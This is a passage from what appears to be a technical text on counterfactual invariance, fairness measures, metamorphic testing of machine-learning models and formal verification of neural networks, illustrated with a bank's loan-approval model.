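If the graph is right, a model that lacks the signature of invariance is not invariant, but a model that has it may still be far from invariant. Suppose the bank's applicants fall into two types that are equally common in each channel, and channel has no effect on type. The model approves the first type when they use the app and the second type when they use a broker, and declines everybody else. It approves half of the applicants in each channel, so its decisions are independent of channel, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision through the other channel.

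The signature compares distributions, while invariance is about individual applications. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independences puts any bound on the probability that a yes-or-no output stays the same when Z changes. Their simplest example has only a binary Z and a binary output. If the output is 0 with probability p for both values of Z, the probability that it stays the same is

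1 − 2p + 2λ, where λ can lie anywhere from max(0, 2p − 1) to p.

The data determine p but contain no information about λ. With p = 0.5, the result can be anything from 0 to 1. If the bank declined only 10 percent of applicants in each channel, the decision would have to stay the same for at least 80 percent of them, but that guarantee comes from the high approval rate, not from independence.

Veitch and colleagues add that the gap may also arise because the data lack some values of Z or the graph omits a common cause of Z and X. They consider the gap unavoidable with observational data. The bank can test its channel contract directly by constructing both applications and running the model on each. For tone, it may have to combine the signature with imperfect rewritten pairs.

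### Counterfactual fairness

When Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues had already introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group.

In this field, the signature f(X) ⊥ Z is called demographic parity, and a bank that satisfies it approves the same share of each group. The signature f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is called equalized odds. A bank that satisfies it approves the same share of people who would repay in every group, and the same share of people who would default. The two measures usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues prove that the causal structure determines which of them a counterfactually fair model must satisfy, but they leave open whether it is ethically sound to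 choose a fairness measure this way.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, look for cases where the converse also holds. One example is a model that predicts whether someone will commit another crime, in a setting where race influences which crimes the police report and prosecute but not who commits them. They prove that a model in this setting is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity. If people instead enter the data partly because of their label and their group, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds. If they enter because of their financial records and their group, as a bank's customers might, it is equivalent to calibration, meaning that people with the same prediction default equally often in each group.

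*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), by Rosenblatt and Witter, claims a broader equivalence. Silva (2024) refutes it with a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Suppose a bank scores each applicant by how many standard deviations her income lies above or below her own group's average, and incomes in each group follow a normal distribution. The scores then have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But counterfactual fairness holds only if an applicant one standard deviation above her group's average would also have been one standard deviation above the average in the other group. That depends on the correlation between the incomes she would have in each group, which no data can reveal because each person has only one income.

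Anthis and Veitch's result still holds because they assume faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly. Silva's score depends on such a cancellation, since subtracting the group average offsets the effect of group on income. But training a model to satisfy demographic parity can produce the same cancellation. The assumption is therefore least safe when developers have optimised for demographic parity and then want to use it as evidence of counterfactual fairness.

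### Deleting the attribute leaves its proxies

Deleting an attribute fails to make a model ignore it when another feature is a proxy, a feature that carries information about the deleted attribute. If the bank deletes the channel field but keeps the broker's fee, the model's predictions can still depend on whether an application came from a broker.

Anthis and Veitch measured the effect with the Adult dataset, which is used to predict people's incomes. They added an artificial protected attribute and set it to 1 in half of the records. In 80 percent of those records, they changed the "race" field to "Other", which made the field a proxy for the attribute. They then introduced label errors that depended on the attribute. On these biased data, a model with access to the attribute was 82.8 percent accurate, a model trained without it was 79.6 percent accurate, and a model designed to be counterfactually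 fair was 77.0 percent accurate. Deleting the attribute therefore seems to have removed only part of the model's dependence on it.

On data without the label errors, the order reversed, with accuracies of 80.3, 81.1 and 82.0 percent. These differences are small, and a model trained on the unbiased data reached 86.7 percent. In another set-up, where the bias came from selecting examples by their input features, all three models scored about 87 percent on the unbiased data.

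Anthis and Veitch trained the fair model with the attribute as an input. For each person, they then ran the model with the attribute set to 0 and to 1 and averaged the two predictions, weighted by the size of each group. A model that can use the attribute directly is less likely to rely on a proxy, and the averaging then removes the direct effect. They prove that this works if the association between label and attribute is purely spurious.

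### Reasonable disagreement about relevance

The graph helps derive what a requirement implies, but someone still has to choose the requirement. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are a famous example. Women had a lower overall admission rate than men, but most departments showed no such gap. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Statisticians call such a reversal between a total and its parts Simpson's paradox.

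One analyst could argue that only the direct effect of sex on admission should be zero, because departments have different numbers of places and a department that treats its applicants alike has done nothing wrong. Another could argue that sex also shapes which subjects people feel able to choose, so the university shouldn't let this influence affect admissions. Both analysts accept the same data and the same graph, in which sex affects the choice of department and the department affects admission, but they disagree about whether this indirect effect is legitimate.

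Counterfactual fairness in its basic form takes the second view. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this example, so the university would have to admit men and women at the same overall rate. Path-specific versions allow Z to influence the output along some paths and forbid it along others. Silva points out that any such method requires value judgements.

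Even people who agree on the routes may disagree on what the counterfactual is. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whose risk of reoffending a court is assessing. They find no established answer to whether Bob would have grown up in the same neighbourhood, with the same schooling, if he had been white. A contract can at least record the choice, for example by listing which fields change with Z and which stay fixed.

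### When invariance costs accuracy

A model that ignores a spurious feature should do better when the spurious correlation changes. Veitch and colleagues make this precise for what they call causally compatible distributions, which share a causal graph and the overall frequency of each label but may differ in their confounders or selection filters. For example, one distribution could contain few books and another many.

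The invariant model with the lowest average loss on the training data is provably also the best invariant model on every compatible distribution if the label causes the input. If the input causes the label, the result requires a purely spurious association. It also requires either that there is no confounding, or that there is no selection and the confounder's effect on the label adds to that of the Z-free part of the input.

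This only compares invariant models with each other. A developer who doesn't know where the model will run may prefer the minimax model, whose worst loss across the compatible distributions is the lowest of any model. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model is not minimax in general. Suppose enthusiastic customers always write long reviews, other customers always write short ones, and readers find every long review helpful and no short one. A model that uses only length predicts helpfulness correctly on every compatible distribution. But sentiment affects length, so an invariant model must ignore length, and if length is the only input, it must give every review the same score.

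The two models are the same if the conditions above hold, the association is purely spurious, and the data satisfy overlap. Overlap means that every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another. The idea of the proof is that a model that gains from information about Z does so on certain combinations of Z and Y. With overlap, a different selection filter can favour the combinations with the opposite labels, where the same model loses. In the review example, overlap fails and the association is not purely spurious, because length affects the votes.

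*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes to resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness by keeping features that cause the label and dropping shortcuts. That works for shortcuts such as hospital tags, but in the review example, length is a cause of the label and the requirement forbids the model from using it. A correct causal graph would show the site what it gives up by imposing the requirement, but the site would still have to decide whether to relax it.

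Fawkes and Evans prove that invariance can be even more restrictive. For almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable that Z affects. If Z affects every variable, the only invariant functions are constants, so the model must give everybody the same answer. "Almost all" has a technical meaning here, and the exceptions can matter. In one of their examples, Z changes a number by exactly 0 or 2, so a function that checks only whether the number is odd or even is invariant. Text may often be such an exception, because changing an actor's name can leave all the other words in place. The result is more worrying for protected attributes such as race, which may affect nearly everything in a person's record.

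### Models that ignore too much

In the cases so far, changing Z did not change the correct label, or the people writing the requirement accepted that it might. A badly chosen contract can require the same answer for two inputs that need different ones. Researchers call the resulting failure excessive invariance and first studied it in image classifiers.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define an invariance-based adversarial example as an input changed so that a human would label it differently but the model's output stays the same. To create such examples, they built a network that can run backwards from its output to an image. They separated the output numbers that determine the classification from the rest, combined the classification numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network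 backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as it gave the first. A search on an ordinary network produced similar failures. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a model for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it.

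Those networks ignored the content of the pictures without being asked to. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that an explicit requirement can cause the same failure. The researchers tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was proven, for 87 percent of test images, to give the correct label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. The researchers produced 100 altered images automatically and 50 by hand, all within the limit, and asked 40 people to classify samples of them. For 37 percent of the automatic images and 88 percent of the handmade ones, at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a different digit from the original.

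The classifier mostly kept its old answers, as the proof implied. Those answers matched the human labels on 63 percent of the automatic images and 12 percent of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the contract allowed too large a change. On the automatic images where people saw a new digit, an ordinary network matched their labels 51 percent of the time, while five networks built to resist small changes did so only 8 to 27 percent of the time.

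A smaller limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues found some excess invariance even in networks trained against changes below 0.1. Some harmless changes, such as shifting a digit sideways, alter many pixels, while changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. No single limit on pixel changes can therefore separate harmless changes from those that change the digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always separates them is as hard as classifying the images perfectly.

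These two papers tested image classifiers from 2018 to 2020, and later work has looked for remedies and for the same failure in newer models. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained another digit classifier to resist small pixel changes. Its accuracy on handmade images with a changed digit fell from 80.0 to 57.9 percent. Training on both kinds of altered image at once instead raised accuracy on the changed digits to 71.0 percent, but lowered accuracy on the small pixel changes from 88.9 to 79.0 percent. Training on one kind after the other worked less well.

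Models that answer questions about pictures can also miss changes that matter, though probably because of what they learned about familiar objects and not because of an invariance requirement. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a test in which five models answered yes-or-no questions about original and altered pictures of seven kinds of subject. For a puma with a fifth leg, for example, the question was "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right on every original picture and on an average of 25.11 percent of the altered ones. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen-3B counted correctly in 138 original pictures but repeated its old answer for 131 of them after an edit changed the correct count. We can't infer from either result how the strongest current models would do.

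*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026), the most direct follow-up, examines how to detect the problem in networks that learn to decide which connections in a graph belong to a tree. After being trained to ignore attachments to the graph that leave the answer unchanged, the networks also responded less often to attachments that change it. A check that edited the original graph would have missed this, because on those edits the networks did about as well as networks without the training. Language models can also stop using correct cues after training to ignore misleading ones, as a later section describes.

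The bank can guard against this by adding pairs that should get different outputs. These need to resemble the pairs that differ only in what the model should ignore. For the urgency model, it could pair a calm complaint with an angry one that also mentions a missed rent payment. If the model rates both as equally urgent, it has learned to ignore more than tone.

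## Testing a model for violations

Once the bank has decided that the channel should not matter, it can look for applications on which the model breaks the contract. The usual method is metamorphic testing, which software engineers have used since the 1990s to test programs when nobody knows the correct output. They only need to know how a change in the input should affect the output. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a database query. Nobody may know how many records it should return, but loosening its conditions should never reduce the number.

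### The test loop

For the lending contract, a single test works like this:

1. Draw an application.
2. Make a copy of it for each channel.
3. Check the precondition, and draw again if the application violates it.
4. Run the model on every copy.
5. Compare the decisions.
6. If they differ, record the copies as a counterexample.

NOMOS writes this loop automatically. It translates a contract into a Python program called a test harness, which for the lending contract would look roughly like this:

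```
while budget > 0:
    x1 = loans.randInput()
    v1 = loans.getFeat(x1, 1)
    x2 = loans.setFeat(x1, 2, 0)
    x3 = loans.setFeat(x1, 2, 1)
    x4 = loans.setFeat(x1, 2, 2)
    if not (v1 <= 500000):
        continue
    d2 = loans.predict(x2)
    d3 = loans.predict(x3)
    d4 = loans.predict(x4)
    if d2 == d3 and d3 == d4:
        loans.passed += 1
    else:
        loans.process_bug()
    budget -= 1
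```

The contract's `input` line has become a random draw, the `requires` line has become an `if` statement that discards unsuitable applications, and the `ensures` lines have become the final comparison. The Python code that calls the model stays the same. Discarded applications don't count toward the budget, so a budget of 5,000 means 5,000 valid tests. `process_bug` removes duplicates, so a faulty application drawn twice counts as one violation.

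The harness can draw inputs from a test set or from a program that generates them. If nobody in the bank's records earns more than 300,000 dollars, the harness will test higher incomes only if the bank also generates applications.

### What NOMOS found

Christakis and colleagues tested eight models against 30 contracts. They ran 5,000 tests per contract and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

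| Data | Model | Contracts violated | Distinct violations per run (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | Neural network | 7 of 12 | 960.0 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | 6 of 12 | 294.8 |
| GermanCredit (loans) | Neural network | 6 of 10 | 295.2 |
| GermanCredit | Decision tree | 6 of 10 | 286.9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 1 of 1 | 22.4 |
| SpeechCommand (spoken words) | Neural network | 1 of 1 | 14.2 |
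| HotelReview (sentiment) | Neural network | 4 of 4 | 3,288.0 |
| LunarLander (spacecraft game) | Trained player | 2 of 2 | 3,459.0 |

Of the 30 contracts, 24 were violated by at least one model. The two COMPAS models were about equally accurate (74 and 72 percent) but differed in which contracts they violated most. One contract requires that adding misdemeanors to a person's record never lowers the predicted risk. The neural network had about 620 distinct violations per run, and the decision tree had none. On the equivalent contract for prior offences, the network averaged 0.5 violations and the tree 90.

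Of the six contracts that no model violated, four held because the models almost ignored the feature. These one-directional contracts allow a model to ignore a feature, whereas an invariance contract would require it to. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often models break invariance requirements, but it does show that the loop finds violations quickly. A run took a few seconds for a decision tree and 5 to 20 minutes for most of the neural networks.

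Christakis and colleagues also used the spacecraft game to check whether violations are useful for training. Their modified training procedure tested the player at regular intervals, saved the starting positions that led to violations, and began a growing share of later practice games from them. They trained ten players this way and ten in the ordinary way. When they compared the player with the fewest violations from each training run, the one from the modified procedure had fewer in eight of ten comparisons and never had more. When they compared the highest-scoring players instead, the one from the modified procedure scored higher in nine of ten comparisons and had fewer violations in seven. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one game, and the tests used the same kind of violation as the training.

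### Skipping model calls

Running thousands of tests can be expensive when a company charges for each call to its model. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LAZ, an extension of NOMOS that skips calls whose results can't change the outcome of a test.

Before each call, LAZ replaces the remaining calls with the full range of values the model could return and works out the range of every variable in the postcondition. If the postcondition is true for all values in these ranges, or false for all of them, LAZ skips the remaining calls. In the spacecraft contract, for example, the player must win at least as many games from the easier start as from the original one. Suppose that after 15 of the 20 games, it has won six from the original start and two from the easier one. Only three games from the easier start remain, so its total from that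 start can be at most five. The contract has already failed, and LAZ skips the last five games.

The order of the calls also affects how many LAZ can skip. The MNIST contract requires that if the network classifies a blurred digit correctly, it also classifies the original correctly. If LAZ runs the original first and the network classifies it correctly, the contract holds regardless of the result for the blurred version, so LAZ can skip the second call. LAZ therefore spends a tenth of its tests trying different orders and then keeps the fastest. It skipped 46.8 percent of the calls for this contract, close to the maximum of 50 percent.

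Isychev and colleagues compared LAZ with NOMOS on 32 contracts. LAZ found the same number of violations and ran 33 percent more tests per second at the median. It was 4 to 60 percent faster on 31 contracts and 2 percent slower on the other.

The bank should expect to save much less. If a contract requires equal outputs from two runs, LAZ can never skip the second run, because the second output could match the first or differ from it. The lending contract has three channels, so LAZ can skip the third call only when the first two decisions differ. Testing a model that usually satisfies the contract would therefore require almost every call.

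### Irrelevant changes in prompts

Metamorphic tests of language software became widely known through CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in 2020. Its invariance tests made a harmless change to a text, such as replacing a person's name or adding a typo, and counted how often the model's prediction changed. Most of the models tested were classifiers, whose outputs were easy to compare because they had only a few possible labels.

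*LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that tests large language models in the same way. It checks metamorphic relations, which are rules for how outputs should respond to changed inputs. The simplest is that a paraphrase should not change the answer. In 561,267 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are now old models, the models violated the relations 18 percent of the time on average. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article about the same experiments, reports that the rate reached 80 percent for some of the 36 relations.

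Newer models change their answers much less often than older ones in a test that adds irrelevant facts. *DERELAB* (2026) gives a model a reasoning problem and then a series of updates, some of them irrelevant to the answer. On the easier problems, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36.2 percent of the irrelevant updates and Llama-3.1-70B after 15.2 percent. The rate was 0.9 percent for GPT-5.1 and 0.3 percent for Gemma-4-31B.

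The same test gives a less favourable result for confidence. Relevant updates shifted GPT-5.1's confidence 1.29 times as much as irrelevant ones on the easier problems and 1.33 times as much on the harder ones, so an irrelevant update had about three quarters of the effect of a relevant one. For most of the other models, irrelevant updates shifted confidence at least as much as relevant ones in some conditions. Such a model could satisfy a contract about its answers but violate one about its confidence.

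*When to Stop Asking* (2026) describes a test of medical decisions by more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received a scoring system and two cases, only one of which contained enough information to settle the decision. Without step-by-step reasoning, adding irrelevant text led the models to make more errors on the case that could be settled and fewer on the other. The extra text apparently made both cases look harder to settle. These effects were generally smaller with reasoning.

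In that test, the irrelevant text sometimes improved accuracy, but depending on it is a violation either way. Averages can hide such effects. If, out of 100 answers, irrelevant text turns five right ones wrong and five wrong ones right, accuracy stays the same although ten answers changed. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports this pattern for several models, including GPT-5.5, on difficult science questions. A test of invariance therefore has to compare the answers to each question with and without the change.

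Other tests change details about the person in the prompt. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses 3,000 short descriptions of decisions in ten fields, such as hiring, and tests models including GPT-5.2. It replaces "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington", for example, or a degree from MIT with one from a state university. The degree change is more open to dispute, because an employer may believe that a degree from MIT is some evidence of an applicant's ability and so not consider a changed recommendation a violation.

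### False alarms

A test can also report a violation when the model is right to change its answer. This happens when the edit changes the input's meaning, as when a typo turns one word into another or a paraphrase drops a condition. *LLMORPH* reports a manual review of 937 violations in which the false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 70 percent, depending on the relation and the task. At a rate of 70 percent, 20 reported violations in 100 tests would include only six real failures.

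*FormInv* (2026) shows how much a few bad pairs can inflate a measured failure rate. It tests whether models judge a mathematical statement the same way after it is reworded. When the rewording changed connecting words such as "if" and "then", four models, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, each appeared to fail 22.2 percent of the time. But seven of the reworded statements meant something different from the originals, and without them the failure rate was about 11 percent. The identical rates in the first result were suspicious because the models differed on other kinds of rewording.

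Comparing outputs can also cause false alarms, because two written answers may use different words and both be correct. LLMORPH compares such answers with a similarity score from BERT, an older language model, so its results also depend on how reliably that score identifies equivalent answers.

Even when every pair is valid, a change in the answer may have little to do with the feature under test. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines tests that change a patient's gender in a medical prompt and count how often the diagnosis changes. Paraphrases that kept the gender the same changed the diagnosis almost as often. The paper therefore recommends using standard statistical tests to compare the effect of any edit with that of harmless edits, such as paraphrases.

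Suppose the bank makes 500 complaints more polite and 40 urgency ratings change. It then rewords the original complaints without altering their tone, and 35 ratings change. Most of the 40 changes probably come from a general sensitivity to wording. If the content stayed the same, each of the 40 pairs is still a counterexample to the contract, and the customer with the lower rating still waits longer. The comparison mainly helps the bank choose a remedy. Training the model to ignore tone would leave most of its instability in place, so the bank should make it less sensitive to wording in general.

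A company's servers can return different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so some changes in output are not caused by the prompt. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests how models rank the urgency of emergency patients, measures this by sending the same 500 cases to Gemini-3-Flash twice. It leaves the repeat test for the other four models to future work, so it is harder to say how many of their changes are random. The paper also swaps gender and first name, together and then separately, which helps to show which of them matters.

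### Finding changes that nobody listed

The tests described so far require someone to think of the change first. A tester who overlooked the metal markers on chest X-rays would not have written a test that swaps them. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, a tool that searches for such features automatically. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator controlled by thousands of internal numbers called channels. Many of these channels each control a single visible property, such as the lighting or the shape of the eyebrows.

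For a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses, DETECT works as follows:

1. It generates a face and runs the classifier on it.
2. It calculates how strongly each channel affects the classifier's score for glasses, and keeps the channels with the strongest effects.
3. It changes one channel at a time by a fixed amount, in the direction that should reduce the classifier's confidence.
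4. If the score drops by more than 40 percent, it shows the original image, the new image and a map of the differences to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures.
5. The vision-language model judges whether the glasses themselves changed. DETECT combines its judgements over several faces by majority vote.

DETECT reports a channel as spurious if it has a large effect on the score but does not change the glasses. This reverses the order of an ordinary test, because the tool first finds what affects the model and then checks whether it should.

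Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that detect glasses with nearly equal accuracy, a ResNet50 at 99.70 percent and a model called SWAG at 99.17 percent. Of the channels that influenced each model, 65 percent were relevant for ResNet50 and 41 percent for SWAG. ResNet50 responded to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG responded more to face width and lighting. For each model, the relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the number examined, so some channels apparently counted as both. This suggests that the generator does not fully separate features, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

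A drop in the score is also weaker evidence than a changed prediction, since a classifier's score for "glasses" can fall by 40 percent while its prediction stays the same. DETECT can find only changes that its generator has learned to make. Chen and colleagues warn that a general vision-language model can't reliably judge relevance in medical images, so a hospital would need radiologists for this last step.

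The researchers then trained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of ordinary and generated images. Its accuracy on unseen generated images near the border between "glasses" and "no glasses" rose from 93.5 to 100 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99.7 percent. They report this as an improvement on relevant changes, so it doesn't establish that the classifier now ignores eyebrows.

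### Patterns behind a single score

A second approach starts from a known change but looks for unexpected patterns in how the model responds. *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (Liao, 2024) gives the example of a model that works well when an image is rotated by less than 10 degrees and fails beyond that. Its average score over all rotations is poor, but it may still be usable with a camera that never tilts that far.

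Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, replace the single score with a grid. They rotate each test image to 31 angles, from −15 to 15 degrees. For every pair of angles i and j, they calculate

δᵢⱼ = √E[(cᵢ − cⱼ)²],

where cᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer at angle i and E is the average over all test images. They make similar grids from the signals inside the network. For a model that handles rotation well, the values are small and grow smoothly as the angles move apart. A sudden jump at one angle suggests that something goes wrong there, and a grid that differs between left and right rotations suggests that the model treats the two directions differently.

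The researchers picked twelve image classifiers that each gave a correct answer at every angle for 66.5 percent of images, give or take 1.5 points. Their grids looked quite different, and three specialists who studied the grids judged some of the models invariant and others not, despite their similar scores.

Liao and colleagues then trained programs to imitate the specialists, using 600 networks. The best type of program agreed with the specialists' majority verdict for 88 to 95 percent of networks, depending on the task, compared with 77 to 83 percent for a simple threshold on the old score. Because the specialists had based their verdicts on the same grids that the programs used, the experiment shows that a program can reproduce their judgement, but not that models with irregular grids fail more often in use.

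The method also requires a change that someone can name and apply in steps, such as a change in angle or brightness. It can reveal an unexpected weakness at 12 degrees, but it will not reveal that a model relies on the hospital marker. Liao's thesis extends the method to image backgrounds, which have no natural order, by arranging them according to how similar they are in meaning.

### Random sampling and adversarial search

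The model described earlier adds 0.05 to the risk score of broker applications with incomes above 200,000 dollars. If 0.4 percent of applicants earn that much, 5,000 random draws from the bank's customers should include about 20 of them, and the test will almost certainly find the fault. If the bank instead draws incomes evenly between 0 and 500,000 dollars, 60 percent of its tests will fail. The bank finds the fault within the first few tests, but this failure rate doesn't measure how many customers the fault affects.

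An adversarial search uses earlier results to choose the next test. DETECT does this with gradients, which show how the score responds to a small change in each channel. In an experiment on 50 faces, the best gradient method lowered the score by an average of 0.581 and took 5.8 seconds per face. Changing each of the 9,088 channels in turn lowered the score by 0.062 and took 139.5 seconds. However, gradients require access to the model's internals, and companies often sell access only to the outputs.

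For text, *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a search that estimates which word most influences a prediction, then removes it or replaces it with a weaker one. This directs the tests to places where the output is likely to change, but it also makes false alarms more likely, because the most influential word in a complaint may be the one that carries its meaning. Someone therefore has to check that the edited text still means the same thing.

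Combinations of changes are harder to test because there are so many of them. Ten harmless changes can be combined in 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) developed TestifAI, which tests single changes and pairs and predicts the results for groups of three and four. In five image and language tasks, its estimates of overall robustness were within 7 percentage points of the measured results, and it needed 60 to 80 percent fewer model runs. If it predicted a failure, the bank would still have to run the model to find a counterexample.

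The bank can estimate how often the model fails in practice by testing it on randomly drawn customers, and a later section explains how to put a confidence bound on that rate. An adversarial search is better at finding rare failures, but the share of its tests that fail is a poor estimate of how often customers will encounter them. The bank could use both methods and keep the results separate.

Neither can show that the global contract holds. If a random test fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is

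(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a violation, the bank has about a 61 percent chance of finding none in 5,000 tests. For the COMPAS contract about prior offences, ten runs found an average of 0.5 violations, or five in total, so at least five runs found none. Anyone who had done only one of those runs would have seen all 5,000 tests pass, even though the network violates the contract.

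If an adversarial search finds no violations, the bank can't calculate the chance that the search missed one, because the search does not sample from a known distribution. Neither adversarial search nor random sampling shows how the model responds to changes that the tests left out. For example, a model that passes every test on the channel may still depend on the broker's fee.

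## Proving that a neural network meets the requirement

The bank's tests can miss a violation, but a proof covers every application in a stated set. Verifiers are programs that search for such proofs. Most need the network's parameters because they work out what the network can return for the whole set at once.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how they do it:

score = ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2) + ReLU(x1 − 0.5·x2)

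ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU is a neuron, which is on when its input is positive and off when it isn't. Let x1 be the applicant's income in units of 100,000 dollars and x2 the channel, coded −1 for the app, 0 for a branch and 1 for a broker. Unlike the risk score in earlier sections, a higher score here is better, and the bank approves anyone who scores 0.6 or more. The proofs cover every value of x2 from −1 to 1, which includes the three channel codes.

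### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that contain every output the network can give as the channel varies. In the simplest form, these limits are intervals. For an applicant who earns 60,000 dollars (x1 = 0.6), both x1 + 0.5·x2 and x1 − 0.5·x2 lie between 0.1 and 1.1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the score lies between 0.2 and 2.2. This interval contains the threshold of 0.6, so the bounds do not establish whether the applicant is approved.

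The true score is 1.2 for every channel. The interval is too wide because it adds up extremes that can't occur together. When x2 = −1, the first neuron returns 0.1 but the second returns 1.1. Linear bounds avoid this by recording how each neuron depends on the inputs. Both neurons are on for every channel, so the score is (x1 + 0.5·x2) + (x1 − 0.5·x2) = 2·x1, which is exactly 1.2. This proves that the applicant is approved through every channel.

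A neuron that can be either on or off needs an approximation. At an income of 40,000 dollars, the input z to each neuron ranges from −0.1 to 0.9. The verifier encloses the bent ReLU curve between straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

Adding the upper lines for the two neurons gives a score of at most 0.9. The lower bound depends on α. With α = 0 it is 0, which is useless, but with α = 1 it is 0.8, which proves approval. A verifier called α,β-CROWN adjusts such lines automatically to tighten the bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, which α,β-CROWN won.

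| Income (dollars) | True scores | Interval bounds | Best linear bounds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 1.2 | Approved through every channel |
| 40,000 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 0.9 | Approved through every channel |
| 20,000 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 | Depends on the channel |
| 5,000 | 0.1 to 0.55 | 0 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.55 | Declined through every channel |

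At 20,000 dollars, the network gives 0.4 at a branch and 0.7 through a broker, so the contract fails and the linear bounds lie on both sides of the threshold. But loose bounds can also lie on both sides when the contract holds, so the bounds alone don't show a violation. To show one, the verifier has to find two channels with different decisions and run the network on both.

### Branch and bound

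The linear bounds in the table are exact because each row fixes the income. They loosen when the income varies too. Suppose the bank wants to prove that the network declines everyone who earns up to 8,000 dollars, whatever the channel. The highest true score in this range is 0.58, but the bounds only show that it is at most 0.623, so they neither prove nor disprove this.

Branch and bound splits the problem and bounds each part separately. If the verifier splits the channel at 0, the first neuron is never off in the half where x2 is positive, so only the second neuron still needs an approximation. The upper bound in that half falls to 0.591. The other half is a mirror image with the same bound. Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

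If a part is still undecided, the verifier splits it again, by dividing an input range or by treating a neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. Once it has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a linear formula, so a solver can decide that case exactly. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, so it may return "unknown". Branch and bound on a ReLU network can also be complete, so that with enough time it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

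Verifying a network can take a very long time. Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, but 40 neurons have about a trillion. Good bounds eliminate most combinations early. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but in the worst case, known methods take exponential time in the size of the network to find one or prove that none exists.

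### Two copies of the network

The proofs so far showed that every application in a set gets one particular decision. The global channel contract allows different decisions for different incomes, so the verifier has to compare two runs. Self-composition turns this into an ordinary question about one larger network. It places two copies of the network side by side, gives them the same income x1 and lets each have its own channel, x2 and x2′. A solver then looks for values with

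score(x1, x2) ≥ 0.6 and score(x1, x2′) < 0.6.

One solution is x1 = 0.2, x2 = 1 and x2′ = 0, so the global contract fails. For this network we can find every income where it fails. The score is the larger of 2·x1 and x1 + 0.5·|x2|. For a given income, it is lowest at a branch, where it equals 2·x1, and highest through the app or a broker. The decision therefore depends on the channel exactly when 2·x1 is below 0.6 and x1 + 0.5 is at least 0.6, that is, for incomes of at least 10,000 and less than 30,000 dollars. The bank could restrict the contract's domain to incomes of 30,000 dollars or more, where the contract holds, and send the other applications to a loan officer.

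The two copies must use the same variable for income. Suppose the bank also wants the scores to differ by at most 0.01 for incomes from 50,000 to 500,000 dollars. Both neurons are on in this range, except that one can be exactly 0 at the edge, so each copy returns 2·x1, a number between 1 and 10. If the verifier bounded the copies separately, it could prove only that their scores differ by at most 9. With a shared x1, the difference is 2·x1 − 2·x1 = 0.

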